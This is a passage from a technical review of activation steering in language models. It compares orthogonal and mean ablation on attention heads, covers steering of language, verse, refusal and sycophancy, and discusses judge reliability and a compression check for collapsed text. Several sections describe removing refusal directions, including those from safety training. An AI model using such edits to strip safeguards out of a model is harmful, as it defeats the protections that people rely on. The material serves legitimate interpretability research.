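This procedure does not require the residual stream, so one could clean a head's over-refusal direction in the same way, using averages of that head's outputs. Wang, Hu and colleagues did not try this.

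### Removing the language of the answer

Language is a convenient behaviour to test because a program can measure it by counting characters. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) steered Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B by editing the residual stream one layer at a time. To find the direction, Srivastav ran a principal component analysis on each layer's activations for 20,000 sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages. Srivastav used the mean-centred variant of ablation, which set the activation's value along that direction to the average over both languages, about midway between them.

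The unedited Qwen model wrote 89% of its characters in Chinese when given Chinese prompts. Removing the direction at an early or middle layer made no difference, but removing it at the last layer cut the share to 17.6%, and most of the answers switched to English. Llama behaved similarly, with its share falling from 93.4% to 26% at the last layer. Srivastav concludes that these models default to English once the signal for another language is gone. This conclusion is more convincing because the edit set the component to the midway value and didn't push it to the English side.

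The difference between layers may exist only because later layers can restore the language signal from the prompt after an edit in the middle of the model, whereas no layer follows the last one. The last layer was also the most fragile, and adding a vector there made the models repeat themselves, so part of its drop could be due to damage.

Random directions were used as a control only for adding vectors, not for removing them. At layer 18 of Qwen, adding the language direction to English prompts produced 99.4% Chinese, while adding a random vector of the same length produced 2.7%. With Chinese prompts, adding the language direction with its sign reversed cut the share of Chinese to 0.1%, while a random vector left it at 86.6%. These figures show that the direction controls the language when added, but not whether removing a random direction at the last layer would have left the Chinese intact.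 In Llama, even adding random vectors caused some drift between languages in late layers.

The ablation also left some of the target language in place, especially in Spanish. Srivastav takes this as a sign that language occupies several directions.

### How many directions a refusal occupies

Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested that idea on refusals. They call a behaviour $t$-dimensional if control improves as the edit covers more directions, up to $t$, and then levels off. Control means that adding the directions produces the behaviour and removing them stops it, with coherent text in both cases. They removed one, two, three or five directions from the residual stream in the middle third of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

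Removing one direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training in both models, and removing more brought little improvement. Even removing five directions did not reliably control refusals in general, such as those caused by an instruction to decline every request. Llama's refusals stayed largely in place, while Qwen's changed but its text lost coherence. Removing the directions for safety refusals had little effect on general refusals.

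Part of this contrast may come from how they recorded the activations. For safety refusals, they compared harmful with harmless prompts. For general refusals, they compared refusing and agreeable answers to the same question, and recorded the activation at the last token, when the answer was already complete. The model's state after it has written a refusal may differ from the state that led it to refuse. Some of the general refusals in the test also came from an explicit instruction, which a model can follow without using anything specific to refusal. The result still makes it unwise to assume that one direction will remove over-refusal in every setting.

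The method of extracting directions from the differences within pairs also mattered. In Llama, clustering and singular value decomposition gave effective control of safety refusals, but principal component analysis did not. Principal component analysis may have failed because it subtracts the average difference, which is the difference-in-means direction, before finding directions of variation.

### Tests on single heads

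All these results come from the residual stream. Few studies test orthogonal ablation on attention heads, and none of the sources discussed here reports using it this way to steer free-form text. The abstract of the July 2025 workshop paper by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues does not mention projection, and their later GCM experiments did not test it.

The missing experiment would take little extra work, because GCM already supplies the prompts, the averages and a ranking of heads. The experimenter would run the verse prompts, remove $u_h$ from the outputs of the top few per cent of heads, and count how many answers become fluent, relevant prose.

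A random control is harder to match in size here than with added vectors, which can all have the same length. A random direction in a 64-number head holds on average 1.6% of the output's squared length, while the behaviour direction may hold far more, so removing the random one is a much smaller edit. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removing a random direction was still a large enough edit to change the text of 42 and 44 out of 50 answers in the two splits, but it hardly changed the number of derailed answers. Foo and Lee also specify a stricter control, which removes a direction that separates two sets of harmless prompts. A head-level version could use two sets of prose prompts.

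Basavaraj and Kumar come closest to a test on individual heads, although they measure how well a model predicts text and don't steer it. They remove the component of each head's output that lies along the head's own value vector at the current token, before the output matrix is applied. This is orthogonal ablation with a direction that changes at every token.

In frozen models, they edited one head at a time and recorded the change in loss (the average prediction error). To check reliability, they measured these effects on two halves of the text, with 64 documents in each, and correlated the results across heads. The correlation was 0.80 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia-160M and 0.53 in Pythia-410M, so a ranking of heads by the effect of a projection can be quite noisy at this sample size.

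The size of the component was also a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. The cosine similarity between a head's output and its own value vector correlated with the change in loss at 0.46 in GPT-2, 0.15 in Pythia-160M and −0.03 in Pythia-410M, so a head whose output lies largely along $u$ is not necessarily a good one to edit.

Their measurements also suggest that zero is not a neutral value inside heads. Head outputs also resembled the value vectors of random earlier tokens, and this background similarity accounted for 48% to 63% of the similarity to the current token's value vector across nine models. Some of this background similarity is unavoidable, because a head's output is an average that includes those earlier vectors. The rest would mean that the vectors within a head share a common direction, as activations in the last residual stream do.

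Basavaraj and Kumar trained small models from scratch with the projection built into every head, and let each head learn how much of the component to remove. Over eight random seeds, removing the head's own value direction lowered the loss by 0.0029 nats compared with ordinary training. Removing a fixed random direction caused no detectable change (an increase of 0.0011 nats, p = 0.197), and the value direction also did better when the two were compared directly (p = 0.0018). The choice of direction therefore matters inside heads too, but the effect is tiny and was measured in models that could adapt to the edit throughout training.

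## The two edits compared on one activation and its effect on the next token

This example compares mean ablation and orthogonal ablation on a single output of an invented attention head. The head outputs three numbers. The first two depend on the style the user asked for, and the third depends on the content of the question. The head's average output is (2, 1, 1) on the original prompts, which ask for prose, and (0, 3, 1) on the contrastive prompts, which ask for verse. Subtracting the first average from the second gives $d=(-2,2,0)$, and scaling $d$ to length one gives $u=(-1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The third number of $d$ is zero because the two sets of prompts match in content.

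For one pair of prompts that ask the same question, the head outputs (3, 1, 2) on the prose prompt and (0, 4, 2) on the verse prompt. The verse score is the score of a next token that would open a poem minus the score of one that would open a prose answer. This example assumes that the head contributes the dot product of its output with (−1, 1, 0) to the verse score, ignoring normalisation and everything that later layers do. The prose activation then contributes −2 and the verse activation 4.

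### Applying each edit

Orthogonal ablation needs the component along $u$. For the prose activation, it is $(-3+1)/\sqrt2=-\sqrt2$. The edit therefore subtracts $-\sqrt2\,u=(1,-1,0)$ and leaves (2, 2, 2). For the verse activation, the component is $4/\sqrt2$, so the edit subtracts (−2, 2, 0) and again leaves (2, 2, 2). The other edits only require copying or adding an average:

| Edit | Prose activation | Verse score | Verse activation | Verse score |
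|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 2) | −2 | (0, 4, 2) | 4 |
| Mean ablation, strength 1 | (0, 3, 1) | 3 | (0, 3, 1) | 3 |
| Mean ablation, strength 2 | (0, 6, 2) | 6 | (0, 6, 2) | 6 |
| Orthogonal ablation | (2, 2, 2) | 0 | (2, 2, 2) | 0 |
| Difference-in-means steering, strength 1 | (1, 3, 2) | 2 | (−2, 6, 2) | 8 |

On the prose activation, the four edits raise the verse score by 5, 8, 2 and 4. On the verse activation, orthogonal ablation lowers the score by 4. Mean ablation at strength 1 lowers it by 1, because this prompt evokes verse more strongly than the average verse prompt.

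Only mean ablation changes the third number, which stands for content. At strength 1 it replaces the 2 with the average, which is 1. At strength 2 the third number is 2 again, but only by coincidence, since every prompt would get the same 2. Suppose a prose prompt about something else gave (3, 1, 5). Mean ablation would also turn this into (0, 3, 1), while orthogonal ablation would give (2, 2, 5) and difference-in-means steering (1, 3, 5).

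Removing the verse direction makes the prose activation more verse-like because the activation's component along $u$ was negative, so setting it to zero raises it. In the two-dimensional head from earlier, both averages had positive components, so removal made the prose activation less verse-like. Whether orthogonal ablation pushes an original prompt towards the behaviour or away from it depends on where zero lies relative to the two averages.

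Difference-in-means steering is the only edit in the table that leaves the two activations different. It shifts both by the same amount, so the model still has the information about which user asked for verse. Mean ablation always makes the head's output identical across prompts, while orthogonal ablation does so here only because the two prompts share their content.

### Zero or an average, the whole head or one direction

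Mean ablation and orthogonal ablation differ in two ways at once. One replaces the whole output and the other a single direction, and one inserts an average while the other inserts zero. Separating these choices gives four edits, here applied to the prose activation:

| | Set to zero | Set to the contrastive average |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Zero ablation: (0, 0, 0), verse score 0 | Mean ablation: (0, 3, 1), verse score 3 |
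| One direction | Orthogonal ablation: (2, 2, 2), verse score 0 | Mean-centred ablation: (0.5, 3.5, 2), verse score 3 |

In this example, the column determines the verse score and the row determines whether the edit preserves the content. The bottom right edit is the mean-centred variant of orthogonal ablation, using the average over the verse prompts. It produces as much verse as mean ablation and leaves the third number unchanged, so in theory it is the most attractive of the four. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues did not include it in their GCM experiments.

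The two edits in each column give the same score because the verse score depends only on the component along $u$. In a real head, the other dimensions usually affect the next token too, so the two scores would differ.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, describe a scale on which one can compare edits that set a component to different values. For a matched pair of prompts, let $a$ be the component on the prompt being edited, $a'$ the component on its partner, and $m$ the midpoint between them. An edit that changes the component to $c$ has the dose

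$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-c)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of 1 means no change, 0 puts the component halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The verse score is proportional to the component along $u$, so the score can be used in place of the component. For the prose prompt, $a=-2$, $a'=4$ and $m=1$. Orthogonal ablation has a dose of 0.33, difference-in-means steering −0.33, and mean ablation −0.67 at strength 1 and −1.67 at strength 2. Only mean ablation at strength 2 moves the score past that of the matching verse prompt.

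For the verse prompt, orthogonal ablation has a dose of −0.33, which is past the midpoint, on the prose side. The same operation therefore removes more than all of the style signal from the verse prompt but only part of it from the other. Ahmad and colleagues make the general point that setting a component to zero or to an average gives each prompt a different dose, determined by the data.

### Which edit suits which purpose

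Mean ablation overwrites the activation, so it can induce a behaviour the prompt didn't ask for. In the GCM experiments, it did so in up to 98% of cases at its best settings. In the example, orthogonal ablation mainly removes the distinction between the two styles and can't raise the verse score above zero, whatever the prompt.

Sometimes the goal is to remove a distinction. With the haiku prompts, for example, a sycophantic model agrees with both the user who loves the poem and the user who hates it. Removing the direction between the two averages should make its critiques of the same haiku more alike, which is closer to what being less sycophantic means. One could test this by checking whether the critiques differ less after the edit.

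Mean ablation can also suppress a behaviour if the experimenter inserts the average from prompts without it. Replacing the verse activation with the prose average (2, 1, 1) lowers its verse score from 4 to −1, while orthogonal ablation lowers it only to 0. The replacement also lowers the content from 2 to 1. For suppression, mean ablation is therefore the stronger edit, but orthogonal ablation preserves more of the prompt.

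### Direct and indirect paths to the output

The verse score in the example is a simplified version of something that one can compute for a real head. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the unembedding vectors of the two opening tokens, and $W$ the head's slice of the output matrix. If an edit changes the head's output from $z$ to $z'$, its immediate effect on the gap between their scores, before the final normalisation, is

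$$(w_1-w_2)\cdot W(z'-z)=g\cdot(z'-z),\qquad g=W^{\top}(w_1-w_2)$$

The example assumed that $g=(-1,1,0)$, which is parallel to $u$. The two need not be parallel, because $u$ describes how the head's outputs differ between the two kinds of prompt, while $g$ describes which changes favour the poem's opening token. If $g$ were $(1,1,0)$, which is perpendicular to $u$, orthogonal ablation would have no immediate effect on these two tokens.

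The formula covers only the direct path, in which the head's output goes straight through the residual stream to the unembedding. The edit also changes the input to later heads and feed-forward layers, whose outputs then affect the scores. Gould and colleagues separated these paths for a successor head in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, using mean ablation as a diagnostic. For the direct effect, they ran the model normally and replaced the head's output with its average only in the final residual stream. For the indirect effect, they let later layers receive the average, then restored the original output at the end. For the total effect, they inserted the average and left it there.

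They then looked at the text where ablation made the model's predictions worse. Cases where the head advanced a number, month or similar item accounted for 38.2% of the added error in the direct test, 27% in the total test and 6.5% in the indirect test. The head therefore seems to advance these items mostly by writing directly to the output, with little contribution from later layers.

("Indirect effect" has another meaning in GCM, where it covers everything that happens when one head's output changes, by either path. There the head is the intermediate step between prompt and response. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, likewise describe activation patching as an estimate of each component's natural indirect effect. For Gould and colleagues, the later layers are the intermediate step, between the head and the output.)

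The direct path's share of an edit's effect depends on the layer's depth. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) ablated layers of a 32-layer model and found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while very late layers had only a direct effect. Heads selected for steering are often in the middle layers, so a calculation like the verse score can leave out much of the effect of editing them.

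Later layers may also offset the edit. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If ablating the head lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up about 0.3. Sometimes the score falls by more than the direct effect, which means later components depended on the head and now perform worse.

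Ahmad and colleagues argue that this compensation occurs because some later components oppose the signal all the time, so weakening the signal weakens their opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four chat models. In each model, they set the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict to several levels and measured the contributions of a set of later components. The contributions of 68 of the 81 components varied reliably with the level. Of these components, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Straight lines fitted to three levels predicted the contributions at levels in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

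For steering, this suggests that later layers will offset a roughly constant fraction of a moderate push, which would shrink the effects of different edits without changing their order. However, the response was linear only for doses between 1 and −1 and levelled off beyond −1. Mean ablation at strength 2 in the example lies outside that range, and strong edits to real heads may too. Ahmad and colleagues also picked components whose effects on words for true and false were easy to read, so the ratio of opposing to reinforcing components may not hold for the rest of the model. They did find the same pattern in attention heads in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test on a name-prediction task followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

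### An exact result for the last layer

One can calculate the effect of a projection on the next token exactly if it acts on the residual stream after the last layer. Only a normalisation and the unembedding remain at that point. *Centered Ablation* derives the result for models that use RMSNorm, a common normalisation that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each number by a learned factor. Let $h$ be the final residual stream with $n$ numbers, $G$ the diagonal matrix of learned factors and $W_U$ the unembedding. The token scores are

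$$\ell(h)=\frac{\sqrt n}{\lVert h\rVert}\,W_U G\,h$$

Let $u$ now be a unit vector in the residual stream, and let $\kappa=(h\cdot u)/\lVert h\rVert$ be the cosine similarity between $h$ and $u$. The projection gives $h'=h-\lVert h\rVert\kappa\,u$, whose length is $\lVert h\rVert\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. Substituting $h'$ into the formula for the scores gives

$$\ell(h')=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}\Big[\ell(h)-\sqrt n\,\kappa\,f\Big],\qquad f=W_U G\,u$$

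The vector $f$ contains one number for each token in the vocabulary and is the same for every prompt. The prompt affects only $\kappa$, which determines how far the scores shift and in which direction. The factor in front is positive, so it doesn't change which token scores highest. (If the model samples its tokens at random instead of always taking the best one, this factor makes high-scoring tokens somewhat more likely.)

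The invented head's numbers illustrate the formula if we treat them as a complete residual stream and set all the learned factors to one. The prose activation has a cosine similarity of −0.38 with $u$, and the verse activation has one of 0.63. After normalisation, their verse scores are −0.93 and 1.55. The projection shifts these scores by 0.93 and −1.55, so both become zero.

*Centered Ablation* checked the formula on eight chat models, using only recorded activations to predict the first token each model would produce after a projection. The prediction matched the edited model's actual token on 96.1% of prompts overall. The match rate was at least 96.3% in seven of the models and 82.1% in Gemma-2-9B.

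Because $f$ assigns a number to every token, it also shows which tokens the edit will favour or suppress. The tokens most closely tied to a happiness direction included "joyful" and "delighted". Those most closely tied to an anger direction were closing quotation marks, which are common in shouted dialogue. Removing that direction moved the anger from the dialogue into the narration. Across four emotions, removing the direction changed the emotion that a judge perceived in the text by an average of only 2.9 points out of 100. Tripling the strength removed 60% of the emotion's words but lowered the perceived emotion by only 19 points. Verse may be equally hard to remove this way, because a model that avoids a few typical opening words can still write a poem.

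The exact formula does not carry over to attention heads, because even in the last layer a feed-forward block usually comes after the heads and reacts to their output. In earlier layers, the change also passes through attention. But part of the result has a counterpart, because orthogonal ablation always changes a head's output by a multiple of $u$ and so moves the residual stream along a single line. In the example, it changes the prose activation by (−1, 1, 0) and the verse activation by (2, −2, 0). Mean ablation at strength 1 changes them by (−3, 2, −1) and (0, −1, −1), which are not multiples of each other, so its immediate effect on the token scores is harder to predict without knowing the prompt.

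### What heads carry and where they attend

*What Drives Representation Steering?* found that steering vectors act mainly through the values that later heads retrieve, and hardly through where those heads attend. The paper tested vectors that make a model refuse more or less often, adding them to the residual stream at every token of the prompt and the answer.

To isolate the effect of the attention weights, the researchers ran each step of the answer twice, first without steering to record all the attention weights, then with steering on the same text while holding those weights at their recorded values. They froze the value vectors in the same way. The table shows how much of the steering effect freezing each one removed, averaged over three models and over tests of inducing and suppressing refusals.

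| What the researchers blocked | Steering effect lost |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention weights | 8.83% |
| All changes to value vectors | 64% |
| The steering vector's own contribution to the value vectors | 47% |
| The steering vector's own contribution to the feed-forward inputs | 45% |

Simple algebra explains part of this. Suppose that steering adds the same vector $c$ to the residual stream $x_s$ at every position $s$, and that $W_V$ is the matrix that produces a head's values. If the attention weights stay the same and normalisation is ignored, the head's output becomes

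$$\sum_s a_{t,s}W_V(x_s+c)=\sum_s a_{t,s}W_Vx_s+W_Vc$$

because the weights sum to one. The head picks up the same extra vector $W_Vc$ wherever it attends, so redirecting its attention would make little difference to how much of the steering vector it passes on.

This argument applies less well to edits of head outputs, because mean ablation and orthogonal ablation change the residual stream by different amounts at different positions. If the experimenter edits head outputs only at prompt positions, a later head also receives more of the change when it attends to the prompt than to the answer. Attention weights may therefore matter more for these edits than the 8.83% suggests. The researchers also caution that some of their findings may be specific to refusal.

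In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), adding a sycophantic persona to the prompt changed the attention pattern of one head in layer 26 more than that of any other head, but removing that head barely changed the model's outputs. The shift in attention apparently resulted from the persona but did not cause the sycophancy, so a large change in where a head attends is a poor reason to select it for steering.

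*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that the heads it steers attend mainly to the user's objection. It suggests that steering them may work by reducing the weight on that objection, so that the model relies more on its original answer. But steering changes a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights for that token, so it can't directly change where that head attends. It can reduce what the head passes on about the objection, or change the attention of heads in later layers. Steering with all attention weights frozen would show which of these effects accounts for the drop in sycophancy.

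## Setting the strength, checking the text and finding out why an edit failed

No formula gives the right strength for mean ablation, so experimenters try many settings and score the text each one produces. The natural setting for orthogonal ablation is to subtract the whole component along the direction. Subtracting half the component leaves some of it in place, and subtracting twice the component reverses its sign. With either method, experimenters still need to choose how many heads to edit and have a way to tell a steered answer from a broken one.

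### Searching over strength and number of heads

The GCM experiments covered 120 combinations of strength (1 to 10) and share of heads (1% to 100%) for each model, task, edit and ranking of heads. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that success rises as either increases, levels off at a point that depends on the task, and then falls.

At low settings, the unedited heads outweigh the edited ones. On the plateau, nearly every answer already shows the behaviour, so a stronger edit changes little. Beyond the plateau, the edit probably damages the text, and answers fail because they are garbled or off topic.

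A single success rate can't show which of these problems caused a failure. *Steering Awareness* used residual-stream steering to push ordinary models, and versions trained to detect steering, towards particular wrong answers to factual questions. Averaged over six strengths, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the intended wrong answer in 34.8% of cases and the ordinary version in 21.2%. But at the highest strength, 55% of the ordinary model's responses were incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent. The ordinary model seemed more resistant partly because it could no longer answer properly. Recording behaviour, fluency and relevance separately at every setting would reveal when a low success rate comes from incoherent answers.

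The GCM grid is finely spaced at the low end but has no points between 10% and 50% of heads, or between 160 and 800 of Qwen's 1,600 heads. Qwen's refusals at strength 7 almost disappear between 6% and 50% of heads, a range the grid mostly doesn't cover.

The search also took a lot of computation. It produced 810,000 answers, and the judge model scored each one in three separate runs, for about 2.4 million judgements. A smaller project could start with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and a few different fractions of the heads, then search more finely where the results look good.

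### The grid average and the best setting

An edit's average over the grid estimates how well it would work at a setting picked at random, while its best setting shows how well it can work after tuning. The two can differ widely. On the verse task, with heads chosen by attribution patching, mean ablation averaged 0.18 in both Qwen and OLMo, but its best setting with fewer than 10% of heads reached 98% in Qwen and only 28% in OLMo. Tuning within that range would therefore make the edit work in Qwen but not in OLMo.

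To choose a setting, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues took the most successful strength for each share of heads, then the most successful share below 10%, preferring fewer heads in a tie. This rule doesn't take into account how well neighbouring settings work. For verse in Qwen, it led to a choice of 7% of heads, just short of the steep drop at 8%. For a dependable edit, it is better to choose a setting whose neighbours also work, even if its own score is slightly lower.

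The best score also overstates how well the edit will work later, because it is partly luck. Each score comes from only 50 prompts, so 96% means 48 successes, which is compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 99%. If ten settings all had a true rate of 80% and their errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 89% on average. The settings in GCM share the same prompts, which makes their errors similar and the inflation smaller, but the search covers 120 settings instead of ten, which makes the inflation larger.

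The averages and the ranking of heads also came from the same 50 prompts. This probably inflates the scores further, because the edit may rely on subject matter that these prompts share. A fair test needs separate prompts for building the edit, choosing the setting and measuring the final result.

### How the judge model decides

GCM uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the judge. The judge rates the behaviour from 1 to 5, and fluency and relevance from 0 to 2 each. An output counts as a success only if it gets top marks on all three.

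For verse, the judge gets only the steered answer and rates whether it is in verse. For the other two tasks, it compares the steered answer with the unsteered one. In one task it rates whether the steered answer shows more hesitation, and in the other whether it offers more suggestions or points out more flaws. An answer that expresses hesitation for a sentence and then does what the user asked can therefore count as a refusal, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that several of their steered answers did this.

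They rejected the older method of searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", because it can wrongly count a style of wording as a refusal. They also report results from that method and say that their own test is more conservative. This is expected because their test also requires fluency and relevance.

Neither the fluency score nor the relevance score measures whether an answer makes sense as a whole or is true. When scoring fluency, the judge has to ignore relevance, completeness and coherence with the wider context. When scoring relevance, it considers only the topic and ignores grammar, coherence and informativeness. A poem about sorrow could therefore get full marks even if every line contradicted the one before. To check for this, an experimenter can add a fourth question about overall sense or read a sample of the accepted answers.

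A human annotator checked the judge on about 200 answers for each kind of judgement, half of them positive and half negative. The two agreed in 82% to 95% of cases, with an average of 87%. The published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines missed positives and false positives in one number) also make it possible to work out the direction of the disagreements, if one assumes that "positive" means that the judge had passed the answer:

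| Judgement | Agreement | Share of the judge's passes that the annotator accepted | Share of the judge's fails that the annotator would have passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.840 | about 73% | about 5% |
| Less sycophancy | 0.824 | about 72% | about 7% |
| Verse | 0.955 | about 93% | about 2% |
| Fluency | 0.824 | about 93% | about 28% |
| Relevance | 0.893 | about 98% | about 20% |

The judge was too lenient by the annotator's standard on refusal and sycophancy, where the annotator rejected over a quarter of its passes, and too strict on fluency and relevance. These errors affect the overall success rate in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger. The verse results seem the most reliable.

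Only one person annotated the answers, so some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste. The confidence intervals in the preprint account for the limited number of answers but not for differences between annotators. If a second person annotated the same answers, we could see how closely two people agree, which limits how much agreement we can expect from a judge model.

### Detecting collapsed text

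A judge that checks for only one behaviour can give nonsense a good score. Arditi describes this problem in an online comment about measuring refusal with two scores, one for refusal phrases and one for the absence of harmful content. If an edit makes the model write "turtle" over and over, the text contains no refusal phrases and no harmful content, so it scores as well as text from a model whose over-refusal was successfully reduced.

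More elaborate judges are also unreliable on collapsed text. In *Centered Ablation*, projecting a direction out of the last residual stream made half of Gemma-2-9B's answers collapse into repetition. Two standard safety classifiers disagreed on the same 120 collapsed answers. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of them harmful, and Llama-Guard-3-8B labelled 98.3% harmful. The two classifiers agreed on 120 fluent answers from the same model.

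This disagreement can produce a spurious result. Llama-Guard's scores for two edits to this model differed by 46 percentage points. When the researchers counted collapsed answers as failures, the gap shrank to less than two points and was no longer statistically significant.

The check that *Centered Ablation* uses for collapse relies on file compression, which shortens repetitive text far more than ordinary prose. An answer counts as collapsed if it is at least 200 bytes long and the zlib program compresses it to less than a fifth of its length:

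```
import zlib

def collapsed(text):
    data = text.encode("utf-8")
    return len(data) >= 200 and len(zlib.compress(data)) < 0.2 * len(data)
```

A hundred repetitions of "turtle" compress from about 700 bytes to fewer than 50, while ordinary English of that length shrinks only to roughly half its size. The check needs a minimum length because very short texts compress badly even when repetitive. The answers in GCM, at about 128 tokens, would be long enough.

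The check can miss an answer that repeats itself only in its last third, or a string of random words, because either may compress to more than a fifth of its length. Running the check on the final part of a long answer would catch the repetition, and a fluency judge should catch the random words. Compression suits verse better than counting repeated phrases, the method Zeng and colleagues used, because a poem with a refrain repeats phrases on purpose.

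The collapse in Gemma has a fairly simple explanation. If the projection shifts the token scores by more than the usual spread of the model's own scores, the same few tokens win at every step. *Centered Ablation* measures this with a collapse index. For a full projection it is

$$\beta=\frac{\sqrt n\,|\kappa|\,\sigma_f}{\sigma_\ell}$$

where $n$, $\kappa$ and the vector $f$ have the same meaning as in the exact result for the last layer, $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of $f$ across the vocabulary, and $\sigma_\ell$ is that of the model's own scores. The researchers tested 144 combinations of model, direction and calibration sample. Six had an average index above one, all from plain projection in Gemma-2-9B, and about half of their answers collapsed. The other 138 had an index of at most 0.90, and on average 0.6% of their answers collapsed. Since only one model crossed the threshold,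 its exact position is uncertain.

The formula doesn't apply to edits inside attention heads, because their effects pass through further computation. But mean ablation at high strength is similar in that it inserts the same long vector whatever the prompt was, so every test of it should include the collapse check.

### New prompts and general knowledge

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues tested difference-in-means steering on new datasets, using vectors from the original 50 pairs. For each task, they drew three sets of 100 prompts. The table compares the results with those from the best settings on the original prompts, for each of the three models.

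| Task | Original prompts, best setting | New prompts | Success on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 64–96% | harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset | 40–80% |
| Less sycophancy | 100% | experts sharing an opinion about language processing | 10–30% |
| Verse | 94–96% | story ideas from Reddit's WritingPrompts | 20–80% |

Sycophancy was the easiest task on the original prompts and transferred worst, perhaps because the vector mainly captured sentiment about the haiku. The scoring may also be partly responsible, because it looks for suggestions and flaws. That suits a critique of a poem, but a model can disagree with an expert's opinion without suggesting changes or pointing out flaws. Asking the judge whether the model disagreed would help to separate the two explanations.

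It is still unknown whether mean ablation transfers, but this would be easy to test because the prompts, the judge and the averages already exist.

The GCM supplement measures accuracy on MMLU to look for wider damage. Accuracy fell as the strength and the number of edited heads increased, and settings that steered more successfully tended to score lower. These drops came from the same kinds of edit that the preprint uses, so they weaken its argument that its fluency and relevance marks already show that the model's abilities survive. However, a model steered to refuse may score lower because it declines questions rather than because it has lost knowledge, so refusals and malformed answers are worth counting separately from wrong ones.

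A stable MMLU score isn't strong evidence that an edit left ordinary answers unchanged, either. In *Centered Ablation*, edits to the last residual stream changed MMLU accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, yet one of them rewrote 88% of a model's answers to ordinary requests. An answer counted as rewritten if its string similarity to the original fell below 0.5. A multiple-choice test compares the scores of four letters, and an edit can keep those scores in the same order while changing most of the model's prose. A judge model rated most of the rewritten answers as no worse, but the rewriting would still matter to a user who wanted to change only one behaviour.

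A single score can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied heads that become active when a model learns to write out long chains of reasoning. They halved the outputs of a group of these heads in a small maths model. Accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but rose from 56% to 63% and from 38.5% to 42.1% on two other maths tests. The fall on AIME is three questions out of 30, so its exact size means little. An average over the three tests would have shown almost no change.

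### Controls

The unedited model is the simplest control, and every comparison needs it because some original prompts may bring out the behaviour without steering. A judge that compares two answers can also pick up differences that don't matter. If the model samples its answers at random, the experimenter can check for this by giving the judge two unedited answers to the same prompt and counting how often it calls one more hesitant.

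Editing a random set of heads shows how much the choice of heads matters. The random set should be the same size as the chosen set and receive the same edit at the same strength. Preferably, it should also have the same number of heads in each layer, because a head's depth affects what an edit does. Several random sets are better than one, because a single set may happen to include an important head.

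Repeating an edit with a random direction of equal size tests whether the content of the vector matters or only the size of the disturbance. *Steering Awareness* uses this control for vectors added to the residual stream. Its trained version of Gemma-2-9B detected 89% of concept vectors but none of the random directions of the same length. The paper also computed directions for the same concepts in other ways and scaled them all to that length. The model detected directions that closely resembled the original vectors in 64% to 96% of cases, and those with little resemblance in at most 9%, so size can't explain the difference. The training had included random vectors as examples to ignore, which makes the result for random directions less surprising, but the design is worth copying.

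For mean ablation, a fair version of this control must also overwrite each head's output, because adding a random vector would keep the head's information about the prompt and so test a milder edit. The replacement could be a random vector with the same length as the scaled average, or the head's average output over unrelated prompts, scaled to that length. The average over unrelated prompts is closer to what the head normally produces, and it leaves the contrastive content as the main difference between the edit and its control.

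Testing the edited model on unrelated prompts shows what else the edit changes. If the edit targets verse, these prompts could include requests for code, a translation, a sum and a summary of a long text. The summary is especially useful for testing mean ablation, because it overwrites information that short questions barely depend on. If the edit is supposed to affect every answer, as a change of style might, the experimenter should check that the code still runs and the sum is still right.

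### When the edit changes nothing

Two quick tests rule out a fault in the code. The first writes each head's own output back unchanged, which should leave the text identical under greedy decoding. The second replaces the heads' outputs with enormous vectors, which should garble the text. If it doesn't, the edit isn't reaching the model. If both tests pass, the experimenter can try a higher strength or more heads.

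An edit can fail even when it reaches the right heads, because the model may have other ways to produce the behaviour. *Refusal mechanisms*, a post from December 2023, describes early experiments on Llama-2-7B-chat in which patching a small set of attention heads was enough to make the model refuse harmless requests. Arditi later gave the number as six heads at a single token position. But when the researchers ablated those heads, the model still strongly refused the requests it normally refuses. Replacing the heads' outputs with those from a harmless request didn't stop the refusals either. Arditi concludes that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, because other pathways could also trigger it.

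Mean ablation can produce a behaviour if the chosen set of heads is sufficient for it, but removing a behaviour with orthogonal ablation requires covering every pathway that could sustain it. GCM's patching scores test only sufficiency, so a set of heads that works very well for mean ablation may do nothing under orthogonal ablation, and this failure would not mean that the ranking was wrong.

Recording the later heads' outputs with and without the edit helps to tell self-repair from redundancy. If those outputs change in a way that restores the behaviour, the cause is self-repair. If they barely change and the behaviour persists, other heads were probably already producing it.

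In *Steering Awareness*, ablating the top five heads in any one layer barely affected detection. The paper links this to self-repair, but a further experiment shows that detection also depends on many layers. The researchers inserted a vector at layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and held the attention outputs of later layers at their unsteered values. For a vector representing anger, the score for reporting an injected thought fell as they froze more layers:

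| Layers with frozen attention | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.723 |
| 29–30 | 0.535 |
| 29–34 | 0.512 |
| 29–37 | 0.482 |
| 29–41 | 0.393 |
| No vector inserted | 0.348 |

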